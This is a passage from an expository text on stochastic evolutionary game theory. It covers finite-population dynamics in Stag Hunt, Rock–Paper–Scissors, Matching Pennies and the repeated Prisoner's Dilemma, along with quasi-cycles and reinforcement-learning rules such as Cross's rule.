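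Ellison's own reply, in a 1993 model, was to have players interact only with near neighbours. Suppose our hunters stand in a circle and each one meets the two people next to them. If two adjacent players switch to Hare by mistake, each has one neighbour who hunts hares, so Stag would earn them 1.5 on average and they stay with Hare. Their other neighbours face the same choice and switch too, so two mistakes are enough for Hare to spread around the circle. In 2000, Ellison showed more generally that evolution is faster when a population can move through a series of intermediate steady states, with only a few mistakes needed for each step.

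Kreindler and Young showed in 2013 that convergence can also be fast when everyone meets everyone, as long as the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. This holds in our example because the Stag peak gets closer to the valley as the sensitivity falls, and below a sensitivity of about 3.1 they merge and disappear. At a sensitivity of 3, the only remaining rest point has 99.7 percent of the population hunting hares. The mean dynamic takes a population from all Stag to a Hare majority in about 16 units of time, and this does not increase with the number of players. At a sensitivity of 4, a thousand hunters who start at Stag would need about 10³⁸ units to leave.

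Fast convergence and sharp selection are harder to combine when neither strategy is much riskier than the other. If a hare is worth 1.6, Stag becomes the better choice when only 53 percent of the population plays it, and the Stag state persists until the sensitivity falls below about 1.7. At that sensitivity, about 10 percent of the population still hunts stags at the Hare rest point.

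## Rock–Paper–Scissors and Matching Pennies: cycles in finite populations

In the Hawk–Dove and Stag Hunt examples, the mean dynamic always settled at a rest point. When strategies beat each other in a cycle, the mean dynamic can instead circle a rest point forever. The pull towards the rest point is then weak or absent, so chance and the details of the revision rule determine how long a finite population keeps all its strategies.

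### Spirals and closed loops

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a player gets 1 for a win, −s for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let x, y and z be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Rock earns z − sy on average, Paper earns x − sz and Scissors earns y − sx. If most players choose Rock, Paper spreads, which makes Scissors the best choice. Scissors then spreads, which makes Rock the best choice again. At the centre, where each share is one third, all three strategies earn the same, so the centre is a rest point for every s.

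The usual measure of distance from the centre is H = −xyz. It is −1/27 at the centre and rises to 0 when a strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation, the growth rate of the product xyz is the sum of the growth rates of the three shares, which works out to

(1 − s) · D, with D = ½[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²].

D is proportional to the squared distance from the centre. If s is below 1, the product therefore grows and the population spirals into the centre. If s is above 1, the product shrinks and the population spirals outwards, getting ever closer to states with a missing strategy but never reaching them. At s = 1 the product stays constant, and the population follows the same closed loop forever.

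### What one revision does to H

Claussen and Traulsen (2007), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, calculated how H changes in a population of N players. Under their pairwise comparison rule, players copy one another as in Hawk–Dove without experimentation, with probability ½ + (w/2) × (the other's payoff minus the player's own). The number w is the strength of selection. The average change in H per revision is

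1/(20N²) − (1 − s)w/(420N).

The first term comes from chance alone, so we can derive it for w = 0. Let i, j and k be the numbers of Rock, Paper and Scissors players, so that xyz = ijk/N³. In each revision, a Rock player switches to Paper with probability xy/2, and a Paper player switches to Rock with the same probability. The first switch changes ijk to (i − 1)(j + 1)k and the second changes it to (i + 1)(j − 1)k. The mean of these two products is ijk − k. Switches between Rock and Paper therefore lower ijk by xy · k = Nxyz on average, and so do switches within each of the other two pairs. Adding the three effects and dividing by N³, we find that H rises by 3xyz/N² per revision on average. The average of xyz over all mixtures is 1/60, so the average rise is 1/(20N²).

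The second term is the effect of payoffs. On average, one revision moves the population along the replicator equation by w/N units of time, so xyz grows by (w/N)(1 − s)D · xyz. The average of D · xyz over all mixtures is 1/420.

For s below 1 the two terms have opposite signs. Chance pushes the population outwards and payoffs pull it inwards, but the push shrinks faster as N grows. The terms cancel at the critical population size

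N_c = 21/(w(1 − s)),

which is about 233 for s = 0.8 and w = 0.45. Smaller populations drift towards the loss of a strategy on average, and larger ones drift towards the centre. The literature calls this change of sign *drift reversal*.

### What the critical size measures

The average gives every mixture the same weight, although a real population spends much more time in some mixtures than in others. It describes the average direction of motion from a random starting point, but not the stationary distribution or how long all three strategies coexist. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (Claussen, 2007) calls the even weighting an approximation and adds that one could define the critical size in many ways. The definition based on this average has the advantage of being easy to calculate.

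Without the averaging, the expected change in H at a particular state is

xyz · [3/N² − (1 − s)wD/N].

This is positive wherever D is below 3/(Nw(1 − s)), so every finite population drifts outwards near the centre. Galla (2010), in *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, made this point first for Hawk–Dove with V = 1 and C = 2. There the drift changes direction at a distance of 1/√(2N) from the even split, which equals the standard deviation of the bell curve we found for this game. In Galla's simulations of Rock–Paper–Scissors with s = 0.5, populations that start close to the centre also move out and those that start far away move in, until both fluctuate at the same typical distance.

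For s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, the typical distance from the centre is about 12 percent of the distance to the nearest edge with 10,000 players, 37 percent with 1,000, and 76 percent at the critical size of 233. A population of that size often comes close to losing a strategy, even though its average drift is zero. The critical size is therefore a poor guide to how large a population must be to keep all three strategies for long.

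The critical population size also depends on the revision rule. In the Moran process, an individual's chance of reproducing depends on its fitness divided by the population's average. For a simplified version that is linear in payoffs, Claussen and Traulsen obtained 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), or about 469 in the example. Selection has half the effect per step in this version, so the population must be about twice as large for selection to outweigh chance.

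Under some rules with the same replicator equation, the population can stop at the centre. Galla studied one of them, the proportional imitation rule from Hawk–Dove, with players who compare expected payoffs. If the population size is divisible by three and the shares become exactly equal, all players earn the same and nobody switches again. For s below 1, simulated populations ended either at the centre or with a single strategy, and the probability of strategies dying out fell like 1/N. For s of 1 or more, they never ended at the centre.

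Payoffs in real populations are rarely symmetric, but the determinant of the payoff matrix, which is 1 − s³ in the symmetric game, plays the same role. Claussen and Traulsen cite evidence that the determinant is positive for side-blotched lizards, whose males have three mating strategies that beat each other in a cycle. With payoffs from field data and strong selection, the critical population size under pairwise comparison is only 20.

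### Neutral cycles

At s = 1 payoffs push the population neither inwards nor outwards, so only the effect of chance remains. Under pairwise comparison, each revision then reduces the expected value of xyz by a fraction 3/N², whatever the current state. After N units of time, in which each player reconsiders N times on average, the expected value has fallen by 95 percent.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied a closely related process in which the loser of an encounter always adopts the winner's strategy. The population moves around the loops as the equation predicts, but chance also moves it from one loop to another, like a random walk. Its squared distance from the centre grows at a rate proportional to 1/N, so the time to reach an edge is proportional to N. Starting from the centre, the average time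 until one strategy disappears is about 0.62N. With 1,000 individuals, the loops in the equation describe the population well for some tens of units of time but not for a thousand. After the first loss, one of the two remaining strategies beats the other and soon takes over.

At s = 1 every mixture lies on a cycle, so the minimal centre of attraction is the whole state space, and Benaïm and Weibull's long-run theorem does not rule out any state.

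*Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) describes a classification of games by how the average time to extinction grows with population size N. This time grows exponentially if the equation has a stable mixture, like a power of N if the mixture is neutrally stable, and like log N if it is unstable. For Rock–Paper–Scissors, these cases are s < 1, s = 1 and s > 1. The logarithm arises in the same way as for pedestrians who start at an even split.

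The difference matters for an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*: one that produces a poison, one that resists it and one that is sensitive to it. In a well-mixed flask, two of the strains soon died out. Reichenbach and colleagues consider this qualitatively consistent with their neutral model, while Claussen and Traulsen read it as evidence of a negative determinant, the equivalent of s above 1. The population size supports Claussen and Traulsen's reading, because in a flask with a hundred million bacteria, neutral cycles would last for about 60 million units of time, so chance alone could not eliminate two strains quickly.

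Neutral cycles are also sensitive to small changes in the model. In *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues, 2026), some individuals become dormant and return later, as seeds do. The returning individuals reflect the population's average past composition, which pulls the current population back towards the centre and turns the closed loops into inward spirals. In simulations of small populations, one type took over in fewer than 50 generations without dormancy, whereas none took over within 250 generations when dormancy was strong.

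Experimentation has a similar effect. Suppose s = 1.2, w = 0.45 and every player switches to each of the other two strategies at a rate μ, regardless of payoffs. Near the centre, payoffs make deviations grow at rate w(s − 1)/6 = 0.015, while experimentation makes them shrink at rate 3μ. The centre is therefore stable if μ is above 0.005. Below that value, the population spirals outwards until the two effects balance on a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts other solutions. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) analyses such a cycle for infinite populations and for finite ones under the Moran process. The long-run average share of each strategy is still one third, by symmetry, so comparing averages would not reveal that the population is cycling.

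### Matching Pennies

Matching Pennies needs two separate populations. A player from one population wins 1 point from a player in the other if both choose the same side of a coin, and loses 1 point if they choose different sides. Richard Dawkins's version of this cycle is the Battle of the Sexes. Males can be faithful or philanderers, and females can be fast or coy, which means insisting on a long courtship. Faithful males do better when females are coy, fast females do better when males are faithful, philanderers do better when females are fast, and coy females do better when males are philanderers.

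Let x be the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females, with N individuals of each sex. Distance from the even split is now measured by H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is constant under the replicator equation, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors with s = 1.

Traulsen and colleagues found in simulations that under pairwise comparison H increases on average at every finite population size, so the population spirals outwards. Claussen later calculated the average change per step as 1/(18N²), which does not depend on the strength of selection. Chance lowers the expected values of x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) by a fraction 1/N² per step, and each product averages 1/6 over all states, so the total is 2 · (1/6) · (1/6)/N². Claussen proved that the same average holds whenever the switching probabilities depend smoothly on the payoff difference, as under the S-shaped rule. H is no longer constant along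 solutions of the equation for that rule, but its increases and decreases cancel when averaged over all states.

The drift reversal that Traulsen and colleagues found in this game occurs only under the Moran process, because that process divides by average fitness. In a single population, this division changes the population's speed but not its path. In Matching Pennies, however, the two populations have opposite average payoffs, as *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) explains, so the division speeds one up and slows the other down.

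Suppose most males are faithful and most females are coy. The males are winning, so even more become faithful, and x moves further from one half. The females are losing, and their share of coy individuals falls back towards one half. A given payoff difference has less effect in the winning population because its average fitness is higher. The movement away from the even split is therefore slower than the movement towards it, and the same is true at every other stage of the cycle. The solutions of the equation now spiral inward instead of forming closed loops.

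For weak selection, Claussen obtained a critical size of about 25/w², so with w = 0.1 each population needs about 2,500 members before the average drift turns inwards. When Claussen made the Moran rule linear in payoffs, a common approximation for weak selection, the inward pull disappeared and the drift was 1/(18N²) again.

Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, compared the same two kinds of competition in a model where parasites benefit from matching the host's genotype and hosts benefit from avoiding a match. In sets of 1,000 simulations, genotypes survived longer under Moran-type competition than under pairwise comparison as the parasite population grew. That order can reverse when selection is much stronger in one species than in the other. Allowing population sizes to vary made genotypes disappear sooner.

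### The long transient under the Moran process

Even above the critical size, a population under the Moran process eventually loses strategies because the process has no experimentation. Until then, its quasi-stationary distribution (the distribution over states, given that it has not yet lost a strategy) can look quite different from the bell curve in Hawk–Dove.

Near the even split, the inward pull is much weaker than at an ordinary stable rest point, because it is proportional to r³ instead of r, where r is the distance from the even split. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, found that the distribution is proportional to exp(−d·r⁴), with d proportional to N, so it is nearly flat in the middle and then drops sharply. Its width shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving the width requires sixteen times as many individuals, compared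 with four times for a bell curve. The average time to extinction still grows exponentially with N. In simulations with N = 100 and w = 0.5, the distribution had formed after about 50 units of time, and fewer than 0.1 percent of the runs had lost a strategy after 100.

*Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* examined the same game with w = 0.3. For N = 100 and N = 200, the distribution has a dip at the even split, surrounded by a ring of higher probability, and a typical population circles around this ring for a long time. The mean-field equation predicts that the population spirals into the even split and stays there. The radius of the ring shrinks like 1/√N, and the time needed for a full circle hardly depends on N. The average of the distribution is exactly the even split, so here too the cycling is not visible in the averages.

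The two results look contradictory, since one distribution is flat where the other has a crater. A likely explanation is that Cremer and colleagues treated the noise as equally strong everywhere. In fact, the random changes in x have a variance proportional to x(1 − x), so they get weaker away from the even split, and a population tends to stay longer where the noise is weaker. With this correction, the density near the centre is approximately proportional to

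exp(4r² − Nc²r⁴), with c = w/(1 − w).

This distribution peaks on a ring of radius √(2/N)/c, which shrinks like 1/√N. The density on the ring is exp(4/(Nc²)) times the density at the centre. For N = 100, the ring is 4 percent higher than the centre at w = 0.5 and 24 percent higher at w = 0.3, so the distribution can look flat at one selection strength and have a visible crater at another. As N grows, the crater fades and the whole distribution concentrates at the even split, so the mean-field prediction is correct in the limit.

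The differences are larger when the payoffs vary with the seasons. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* also studies a version in which one payoff of each sex rises and falls periodically by up to half a point. The mean-field solution then follows a small loop close to the even split, far from the extinction of any strategy. But in populations of 50 to 200 of each sex, strategies disappeared more than ten times sooner than with constant payoffs. In every period, the most likely states pass very close to the edges of the state space, where a few chance events are enough to eliminate a strategy.

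## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies

Populations cycle in Rock–Paper–Scissors because every strategy loses to another one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator equation has a stable state in which everyone defects. A finite population can still cycle through all its strategies, and it may spend most of its time at one that is unstable under the equation.

In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.1. Each pair plays ten rounds. ALLC players always cooperate and ALLD players always defect. TFT ("tit-for-tat") players cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move, and they lose 0.8 per match for the effort of remembering it. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*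 (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) uses these values, most of which come from an earlier study by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak. The table gives a player's total payoff from a match.

| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

The best reply to ALLD is ALLD, the best reply to TFT is ALLC, which earns the same rewards without TFT's cost, and the best reply to ALLC is ALLD. So ALLD is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that is the unique best reply to itself. Under the replicator equation, a few newcomers in a population of defectors therefore die out. But TFT players do so well with each other that they earn more than defectors once they make up about 10 percent of a population that otherwise plays ALLD.

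### A chain of three uniform populations

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies the three strategies in finite populations with mutation. The population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, and its time average can be concentrated entirely on TFT.

The reason is easiest to see when mutations are very rare. A mutant's strategy then either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, so at almost any moment everyone plays the same strategy. The process reduces to a chain with three states, one for each strategy. The probability of a move is the probability that a particular mutant appears, multiplied by the probability ρ that its strategy takes over. Under the Moran process,

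ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ)), with k running from 1 to N − 1,

where fᵢ is the payoff of the mutant's strategy when i players use it, and gᵢ is the payoff of the original strategy at that point.

With 100 players, a single TFT mutant takes over an ALLD population with a probability of 1.9 percent. A single ALLC mutant takes over from TFT with a probability of 2.9 percent, and a single ALLD mutant takes over from ALLC with a probability of 41 percent. ALLC occasionally gives way to TFT, but TFT practically never gives way to ALLD, nor ALLD to ALLC. On average, ALLD lasts until 51 TFT mutants have appeared, TFT until 35 ALLC mutants have appeared, and ALLC until 2.5 ALLD mutants have appeared. If all mutations are equally likely, the share of time the population spends in each strategy is nearly proportional to these three numbers.

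| Rounds per match | Players | ALLD | TFT | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 10 | 100 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the fourth row, ALLD is still the only strict equilibrium, yet the population plays TFT 89 percent of the time. With 100 rounds, the cost of 0.8 and the loss in the first round hardly matter. If both were exactly zero, a TFT mutant would take over from ALLD with a probability of about 1/√N, because TFT players earn three times as much against each other as defectors do. ALLC would be exactly as good as TFT, so an ALLC mutant would take over from TFT with a probability of only 1/N. A large population would therefore stay at TFT much longer than at ALLD, and TFT's share of the time would rise from 89 percent with 100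 players to 99 percent with 10,000.

With a positive cost, TFT mutants must become common enough by chance before they can outdo the defectors. The number of mutants that must arise before this happens grows like exp(0.009N) with ten rounds and exp(0.00007N) with a hundred, so ALLD dominates in a large enough population. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) likewise describes Imhof and colleagues as finding that, for small mutation rates, evolution selects defection in an infinite population but can select TFT in a finite population of suitable size.

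Not every revision rule allows this reduction. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives conditions for it that hold for many models in which players can only imitate, as long as selection strength is finite and fitness is positive. Best-response dynamics don't meet these conditions, because they let players adopt strategies that nobody uses, even without mutation.

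The limit theorems do not rule out that the stationary distribution concentrates on TFT, because the chain requires a mutation rate that falls as the population grows. A takeover between two nearly equal strategies can last about N generations, or N² births, so the mutation probability must be well below 1/N². The mean dynamic of a large population is then the replicator equation without mutation. The theorem of Benaïm and Le Boudec implies that the stationary distributions can converge only to an invariant distribution of this equation. All three uniform populations are rest points, so any division of the time among them is invariant, including one that gives all the time to TFT.

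### The pattern of mutations

Even when mutations are extremely rare, the long-run outcome depends on which ones occur. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, showed this first for two strategies, A and B. In the long run, A is more common if the rate of mutation from B to A, multiplied by the probability that an A mutant takes over, exceeds the same product for B. Sufficiently unequal mutation rates can thus reverse any advantage in the game, as long as selection is not infinitely strong. In our example with 100 players and ten rounds, if defectors mutated into TFT ten times less often than assumed, the share of time the population spends at ALLD would rise from 58 to 93 percent.

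García and Traulsen did not vary mutation in the three-strategy game itself, because any alternative to equal rates seemed arbitrary to them. They also considered the choice of strategies biased, since two of the three always cooperate with each other and with themselves. They instead used all eight deterministic strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. Three binary digits describe each strategy, giving its move in the first round, after the opponent cooperates, and after the opponent defects.

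With equal mutation rates between all eight strategies, TFT was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. García and Traulsen then allowed only mutations that change a single digit of a strategy's code. TFT and ALLC differ in one digit, but ALLD and TFT differ in two, so defectors could no longer turn into TFT players in one step. The range in which TFT was the most common strategy shrank sharply, and ALLD overtook it at much weaker selection. The population also spent a smaller share of its time in fully cooperative states. García and Traulsen also tested a less natural mutation pattern by exchanging the digit codes of two strategies, and a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common one under strong selection.

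### Mutation at a fixed rate

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, note that models now routinely assume rare mutation because it makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster. But they cite experiments with people in which mutation rates were far too high for that assumption. In their model, 100 players choose between ALLD, ALLC and a generous version of TFT that forgives one defection in ten. Cooperating costs a player 70 percent of the benefit the other player receives. When at most about 0.4 percent of revisions were mutations, virtually everyone defected all the time. At mutation rates of 2.5 to 6 percent, most players used the generous version of TFT, and about 90 percent of moves were cooperative.

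Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps adding generous players to a defecting population, so they can more easily become numerous enough to succeed. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, and the generous version of TFT does strictly better against them than ALLC does. In the chain, a cooperative population becomes vulnerable when ALLC spreads by chance, and this advantage prevents that.

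If we fix the mutation rate and let the population grow, the mean dynamic is the replicator equation with additional terms for mutation. Let u be the probability that an offspring has a particular strategy other than its parent's, so that 2u is the total mutation probability. For the payoffs in our first table, Bladon and colleagues found two thresholds:

- Below u = 0.0016, the equation has a stable rest point near ALLD, and its mixed rest point with all three strategies is unstable.
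- Between 0.0016 and 0.005, both rest points are stable, and the starting point determines where the population goes.
- Above 0.005, the rest point near ALLD no longer exists, and only the mixed one is stable.

With mutation, the equation can also settle into a cycle. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game with infinitely many rounds, where only the average payoff per round counts and TFT costs c per round. Without mutation, if c is not too large, there is an unstable mixed rest point where a share c of the population defects and the rest are split about equally between TFT and ALLC. A population near this point circles through TFT, ALLC and ALLD in loops that grow at a rate of about c/4, until defectors take over for good. The replicator equation, which has no mutation, cannot have a limit cycle with only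 three strategies, whatever the payoffs.

Adding mutation changes this. Toupo and colleagues found stable limit cycles in all six cases where just one strategy can mutate into just one other, and also when all mutations are equally likely. In one example, where c was 0.04 and 8 percent of defectors' offspring became ALLC players, defectors were almost absent except during brief spikes.

The cycles exist only for certain combinations of c and the mutation rate. At one boundary of this region, the cycle shrinks to a point and the mixed rest point becomes stable (a Hopf bifurcation). At the other boundary, the cycle runs into an unstable rest point and disappears. This second boundary passes through the point where c and the mutation rate are both zero, so arbitrarily small values can produce a cycle if they are in the right proportion. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that this is true for every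 pattern of mutation.

### Noise that keeps a damped cycle going

A finite population can also cycle when the equation has no limit cycle. McKane and Newman explained how, using a model of predators and prey, in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*. In their mean-field equation, the numbers of both species oscillate for a while and then settle. In a simulation with 3,200 sites for animals, the numbers kept oscillating strongly. But the average of 500 simulations was almost indistinguishable from the solution of the equation, because the cycles in different runs were out of step and cancelled.

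The explanation starts from the equation near its stable rest point x*. We write the population state as x* + ξ/√N, where ξ is the rescaled deviation. For large N, the deviation approximately follows

dξ/dt = Aξ + η.

A contains the first derivatives of the mean dynamic, as in the formula for the covariance matrix in Hawk–Dove. η is demographic noise, the randomness that comes from having finitely many players. Its covariance matrix is Q from the same formula, and its values at different times are independent.

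With three strategies, two shares describe the population, so A and Q are 2 × 2 matrices. We split ξ and η into waves of angular frequency ω. Differentiating such a wave multiplies it by iω, so

(iω − A)ξ̃ = η̃,

where ξ̃ and η̃ are the amplitudes of the waves. Solving for the first share and averaging its squared amplitude gives the *power spectrum*, which describes how strongly the share fluctuates at each frequency:

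P(ω) = (α + Q₁₁ω²) / [(ω² − Ω²)² + Γ²ω²].

Here Ω² is the determinant of A, Γ = −(A₁₁ + A₂₂), and α = A₂₂²Q₁₁ − 2A₁₂A₂₂Q₁₂ + A₁₂²Q₂₂. Suppose the eigenvalues of A are −a ± ib. Then Γ = 2a, Ω² = a² + b², and deviations in the mean dynamic circle the rest point with angular frequency b while shrinking at rate a. If a is much smaller than b, the denominator is about b⁴ at ω = 0 but only about 4a²b² at ω = b. Fluctuations at frequencies near b are therefore stronger than very slow ones by a factor of at least about b²/(4a²).

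Demographic noise drives oscillations through resonance, as well-timed pushes drive a swing. The noise contains all frequencies equally, so it always includes the system's resonant frequency. These oscillations are called *quasi-cycles*.

Bladon and colleagues applied the method to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For the Moran process with u = 0.01, the rest point has 32 percent ALLC, 14 percent ALLD and 54 percent TFT. The eigenvalues are −0.016 ± 0.050i, where one unit of time is the time in which each player faces possible replacement once on average. In the mean dynamic, a disturbance loses 87 percent of its size in each turn around the rest point, so the cycling would soon die out. But the predicted spectrum P(ω) for the share of ALLC peaks near ω = 0.05, where it is about twelve times as high as at zero. Simulations with 12,000 players had the peak at this frequency and matched the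 whole predicted spectrum almost perfectly.

The covariance formula gives a variance of about 9.7/N for the share of defectors, or a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points with 12,000 players. If each player chose a strategy independently with the probabilities at the rest point, the standard deviation would be 0.3 points. With 1,000 players, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 10 points around a mean of 14%, which is too large for the linear approximation because the share of defectors cannot fall below zero.

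As u falls towards 0.0016, the rate a goes to zero and the quasi-cycles become larger and more regular. Below that threshold, the mixed rest point is unstable and a limit cycle can replace it. The two kinds of cycle can look alike in a single simulation, but a quasi-cycle shrinks like 1/√N as the population grows, while a limit cycle keeps its size. Which one occurs also depends on the revision rule. Bladon and colleagues compared four rules and found that the mixed rest point becomes unstable at a higher mutation rate under the S-shaped imitation rule than under the other three. The S-shaped rule is therefore the closest to instability at any mutation rate where the rest point is stable under all four, and it had the largest and fastest quasi-cycles in their comparison.

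### Two learners in place of a population

Galla found the same behaviour in a model with only two players, who repeatedly play ten-round matches against each other. Each player keeps a score for ALLC, ALLD and TFT and uses the logit rule to choose among them. After each batch of matches, the player adds to each score the average payoff that the strategy would have earned against the opponent's choices in that batch. Old scores shrink by a fraction λ at every update.

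With very large batches, the players see each other's choice probabilities exactly, and learning becomes deterministic. When the steps are also small, learning follows the replicator equation with an extra term for memory loss, which acts much like mutation. With little memory loss, the only stable rest point is near ALLD. With more, a cycle appears alongside it, and with still more, a stable mixture of mostly TFT and ALLC replaces the cycle.

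With smaller batches, each player has only a rough estimate of the opponent's choice probabilities. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so batch size takes the place of N in the calculation. These errors again sustained quasi-cycles around a stable mixture. The predicted spectrum was very accurate for moderate and large batches and reasonably accurate for batches of ten matches, but it failed when players updated after every match.

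Batch size also affected which strategy the players used most. When λ was only 0.0001, they mostly defected if the batches were large, as the deterministic equation predicts, but mostly played TFT if the batches were small.

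## Two players who learn from their own payoffs

Galla's two learners compared what each strategy would have earned against the opponent's choices. Other learning rules need only the payoff from a player's own last action. With only two players, chance has to average out over many rounds instead of many people, so the amount by which one round changes the players' probabilities of choosing each action takes the place of 1/N.

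### Cross's rule and the replicator equation

The standard example bears the name of the economist John Cross. Two people play the same game over and over, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose that a player has just chosen action i, which had probability xᵢ, and received r. The probabilities then change as follows:

xᵢ → xᵢ + αr(1 − xᵢ), and xⱼ → xⱼ − αr·xⱼ for every other action j.

The probability of the action just played rises by a fraction αr of its distance to 1, where α is the step size and r is the payoff. If α is 0.1 and the payoff is 0.5, a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.62. A poor payoff also raises the probability, but by less.

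Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of action i against the opponent's current probabilities. With probability xᵢ, the player chooses i, and xᵢ gains αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ, the player chooses j instead, and xᵢ loses αuⱼxᵢ. Adding these up gives an expected change per round of

α · xᵢ(uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ).

This is the replicator equation for two populations, with each player's probabilities in place of a population's shares. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to this equation as the step α goes to zero, if one unit of time is 1/α rounds. Like Kurtz's theorem, the result holds over a fixed stretch of time. There are T/α rounds up to time T, and each adds a random error with variance at most α². The variance of the accumulated error is therefore at most αT, a bound that goes to zero with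 α if T is fixed, but not if T grows like 1/α.

Cross's rule matches the replicator equation because it is linear in the payoff, so a single result has the right effect on average. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) designed learners to follow other equations, whose rules respond only to positive payoff advantages. Such a rule gives the wrong average when applied to single results, as copy-if-better did in Hawk–Dove, so their learners average the last K rewards before each update. The learners follow the intended equation if K goes to infinity while αK goes to zero, so that the probabilities hardly change while the rewards accumulate.

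### Two actions that pay the same

If a player's two actions both always give a payoff of r, the mean-field equation keeps the probability x of action 1 constant, whatever its value. In the learning process itself, x rises by αr(1 − x) with probability x and falls by αr·x with probability 1 − x, so its expected change is zero. This makes x a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that stays between fixed bounds, as x does between 0 and 1, must converge.

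To see where it converges, look at x(1 − x), which is zero only if the player is certain of one action. The variance of each change is α²r²x(1 − x), and so

E[x(1 − x)] shrinks by the factor 1 − α²r² in every round.

The probability x of playing action 1 therefore converges to 0 or 1. Since its expected value never changes, it converges to 1 with a probability equal to its starting value. A player who starts at 0.3 ends up with action 1 in 30 percent of cases and with action 2 in the rest. With αr = 0.1, E[x(1 − x)] falls by 63 percent in 100 rounds. In general, a fall of this size takes about 1/(αr)² rounds, or 1/(αr²) units of the equation's time. A smaller step delays the departure from the equation but does not prevent it.

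A player can even become certain of the worse action. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) uses a game in which action U pays 2 and action D pays 1, whatever the other player does. Under the replicator equation, the probability of U always goes to 1. A player who follows Cross's rule, with αr equal to 0.2 for U and 0.1 for D, and starts at an even split has a 0.28 percent probability of never choosing U, which is the product of 1 − ½ · 0.9ᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, …. The player may also try U a few times and then drop it for good, but the total probability of ending with D is at most 1.9 percent, because the expected value of exp(−7.9x), where x is the probability of U, never rises. If the step is ten times smaller, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁷.

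The theorem's limit is therefore a good guide to this game if learning is slow, but not to games in which the equation keeps cycling. If all payoffs are positive and each player has two actions, each player always has an action with a probability of at least one half. From any round, the probability that both players repeat these actions forever is at least some fixed positive number, so this eventually happens. Two players of Matching Pennies who get 2 for winning and 1 for losing thus end up repeating one pair of actions forever, although the loser would always gain by switching.

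Hopkins and Posch cite Börgers and Sarin as showing that learning with a constant step may converge to a pure state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, sees this as a weakness of Cross's rule, because players ought to learn a strict equilibrium, where any deviation lowers their payoff, and the rule does not guarantee that they will.

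### Payoffs that disappoint

Cross's rule is a special case of a model that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s. In the general model, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action when its payoff exceeds an aspiration level and less likely when the payoff falls below it.

The mean-field equation changes when a disappointing payoff makes a player less likely to repeat an action. Suppose that exactly one of two actions succeeds in each round, and that it is action 1 in 70 percent of rounds. A success moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction α closer to 1, and a failure moves the probability of the other action closer to 1 by the same fraction. Action 1 then becomes more likely in 70 percent of rounds, whatever the player does, so the expected change in its probability x is α(0.7 − x). In the mean-field equation, x settles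 at 0.7, although a player who always chose action 1 would succeed more often. In the working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which the replicator equation is the limit and found that such *probability matching* can enter when those conditions fail.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, disappointment produces a stable rest point that does not survive in the long run. Let two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors 1 each, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0, and let both players aspire to 2. In units of the largest possible deviation from 2, the four payoffs have strengths of 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1. A satisfying result moves the action's probability towards 1 by a fraction α times its strength, and a disappointing one moves it towards 0 in the same way. If both players cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p is

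α(1 − p)(½ − p − p²).

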